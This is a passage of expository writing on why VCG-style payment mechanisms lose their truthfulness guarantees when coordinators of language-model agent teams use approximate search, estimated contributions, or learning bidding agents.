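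The payments work because each user's net benefit, the value they get from the outcome minus their payment, equals their marginal contribution to W. A user cannot increase this benefit by reporting falsely if the others report honestly and the coordinator always finds the best outcome.

*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) explains why this guarantee does not carry over to teams of language models. The mechanism requires the coordinator to find the exact optimum, but there are usually too many possible teams for a task to check them all, so practical systems use shortcuts. In Eslami's simulation with eight artificial agents, a rule that adds one agent at a time achieved 99.5 per cent of the best possible value, but as little as 66 per cent when the estimates were noisy or returns from agents did not diminish as expected.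 If the coordinator can miss the best outcome, a user may gain from a false report that steers it towards a better one.

The payments would also require users to express every outcome in money, at a constant rate, and the coordinator to know exactly how much each agent contributed. With language models, the coordinator would have only estimates of those contributions. Eslami does not settle whether payments based on estimates could come close to the ideal.

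Another obstacle is that the users' payments do not generally sum to zero. In the server example, the two winners pay a total of 8 out of a value of 17. If the coordinator refunded each user's payment, users would lose their reason to be honest. Somebody outside the group therefore has to be entitled to the money, as with Holmstrom's partners.

Learning agents can undermine the mechanism even when the payments are exact. With a single item for sale, VCG is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A person who bids directly in one such auction can do no better than bid their true value. But Kolumbus and Nisan report that when regret-minimising agents bid in repeated second-price auctions, users can gain by giving their agents a false value. In repeated first-price auctions, users do best by giving their agents their true value, even though people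 who bid for themselves have a reason to bid below it.
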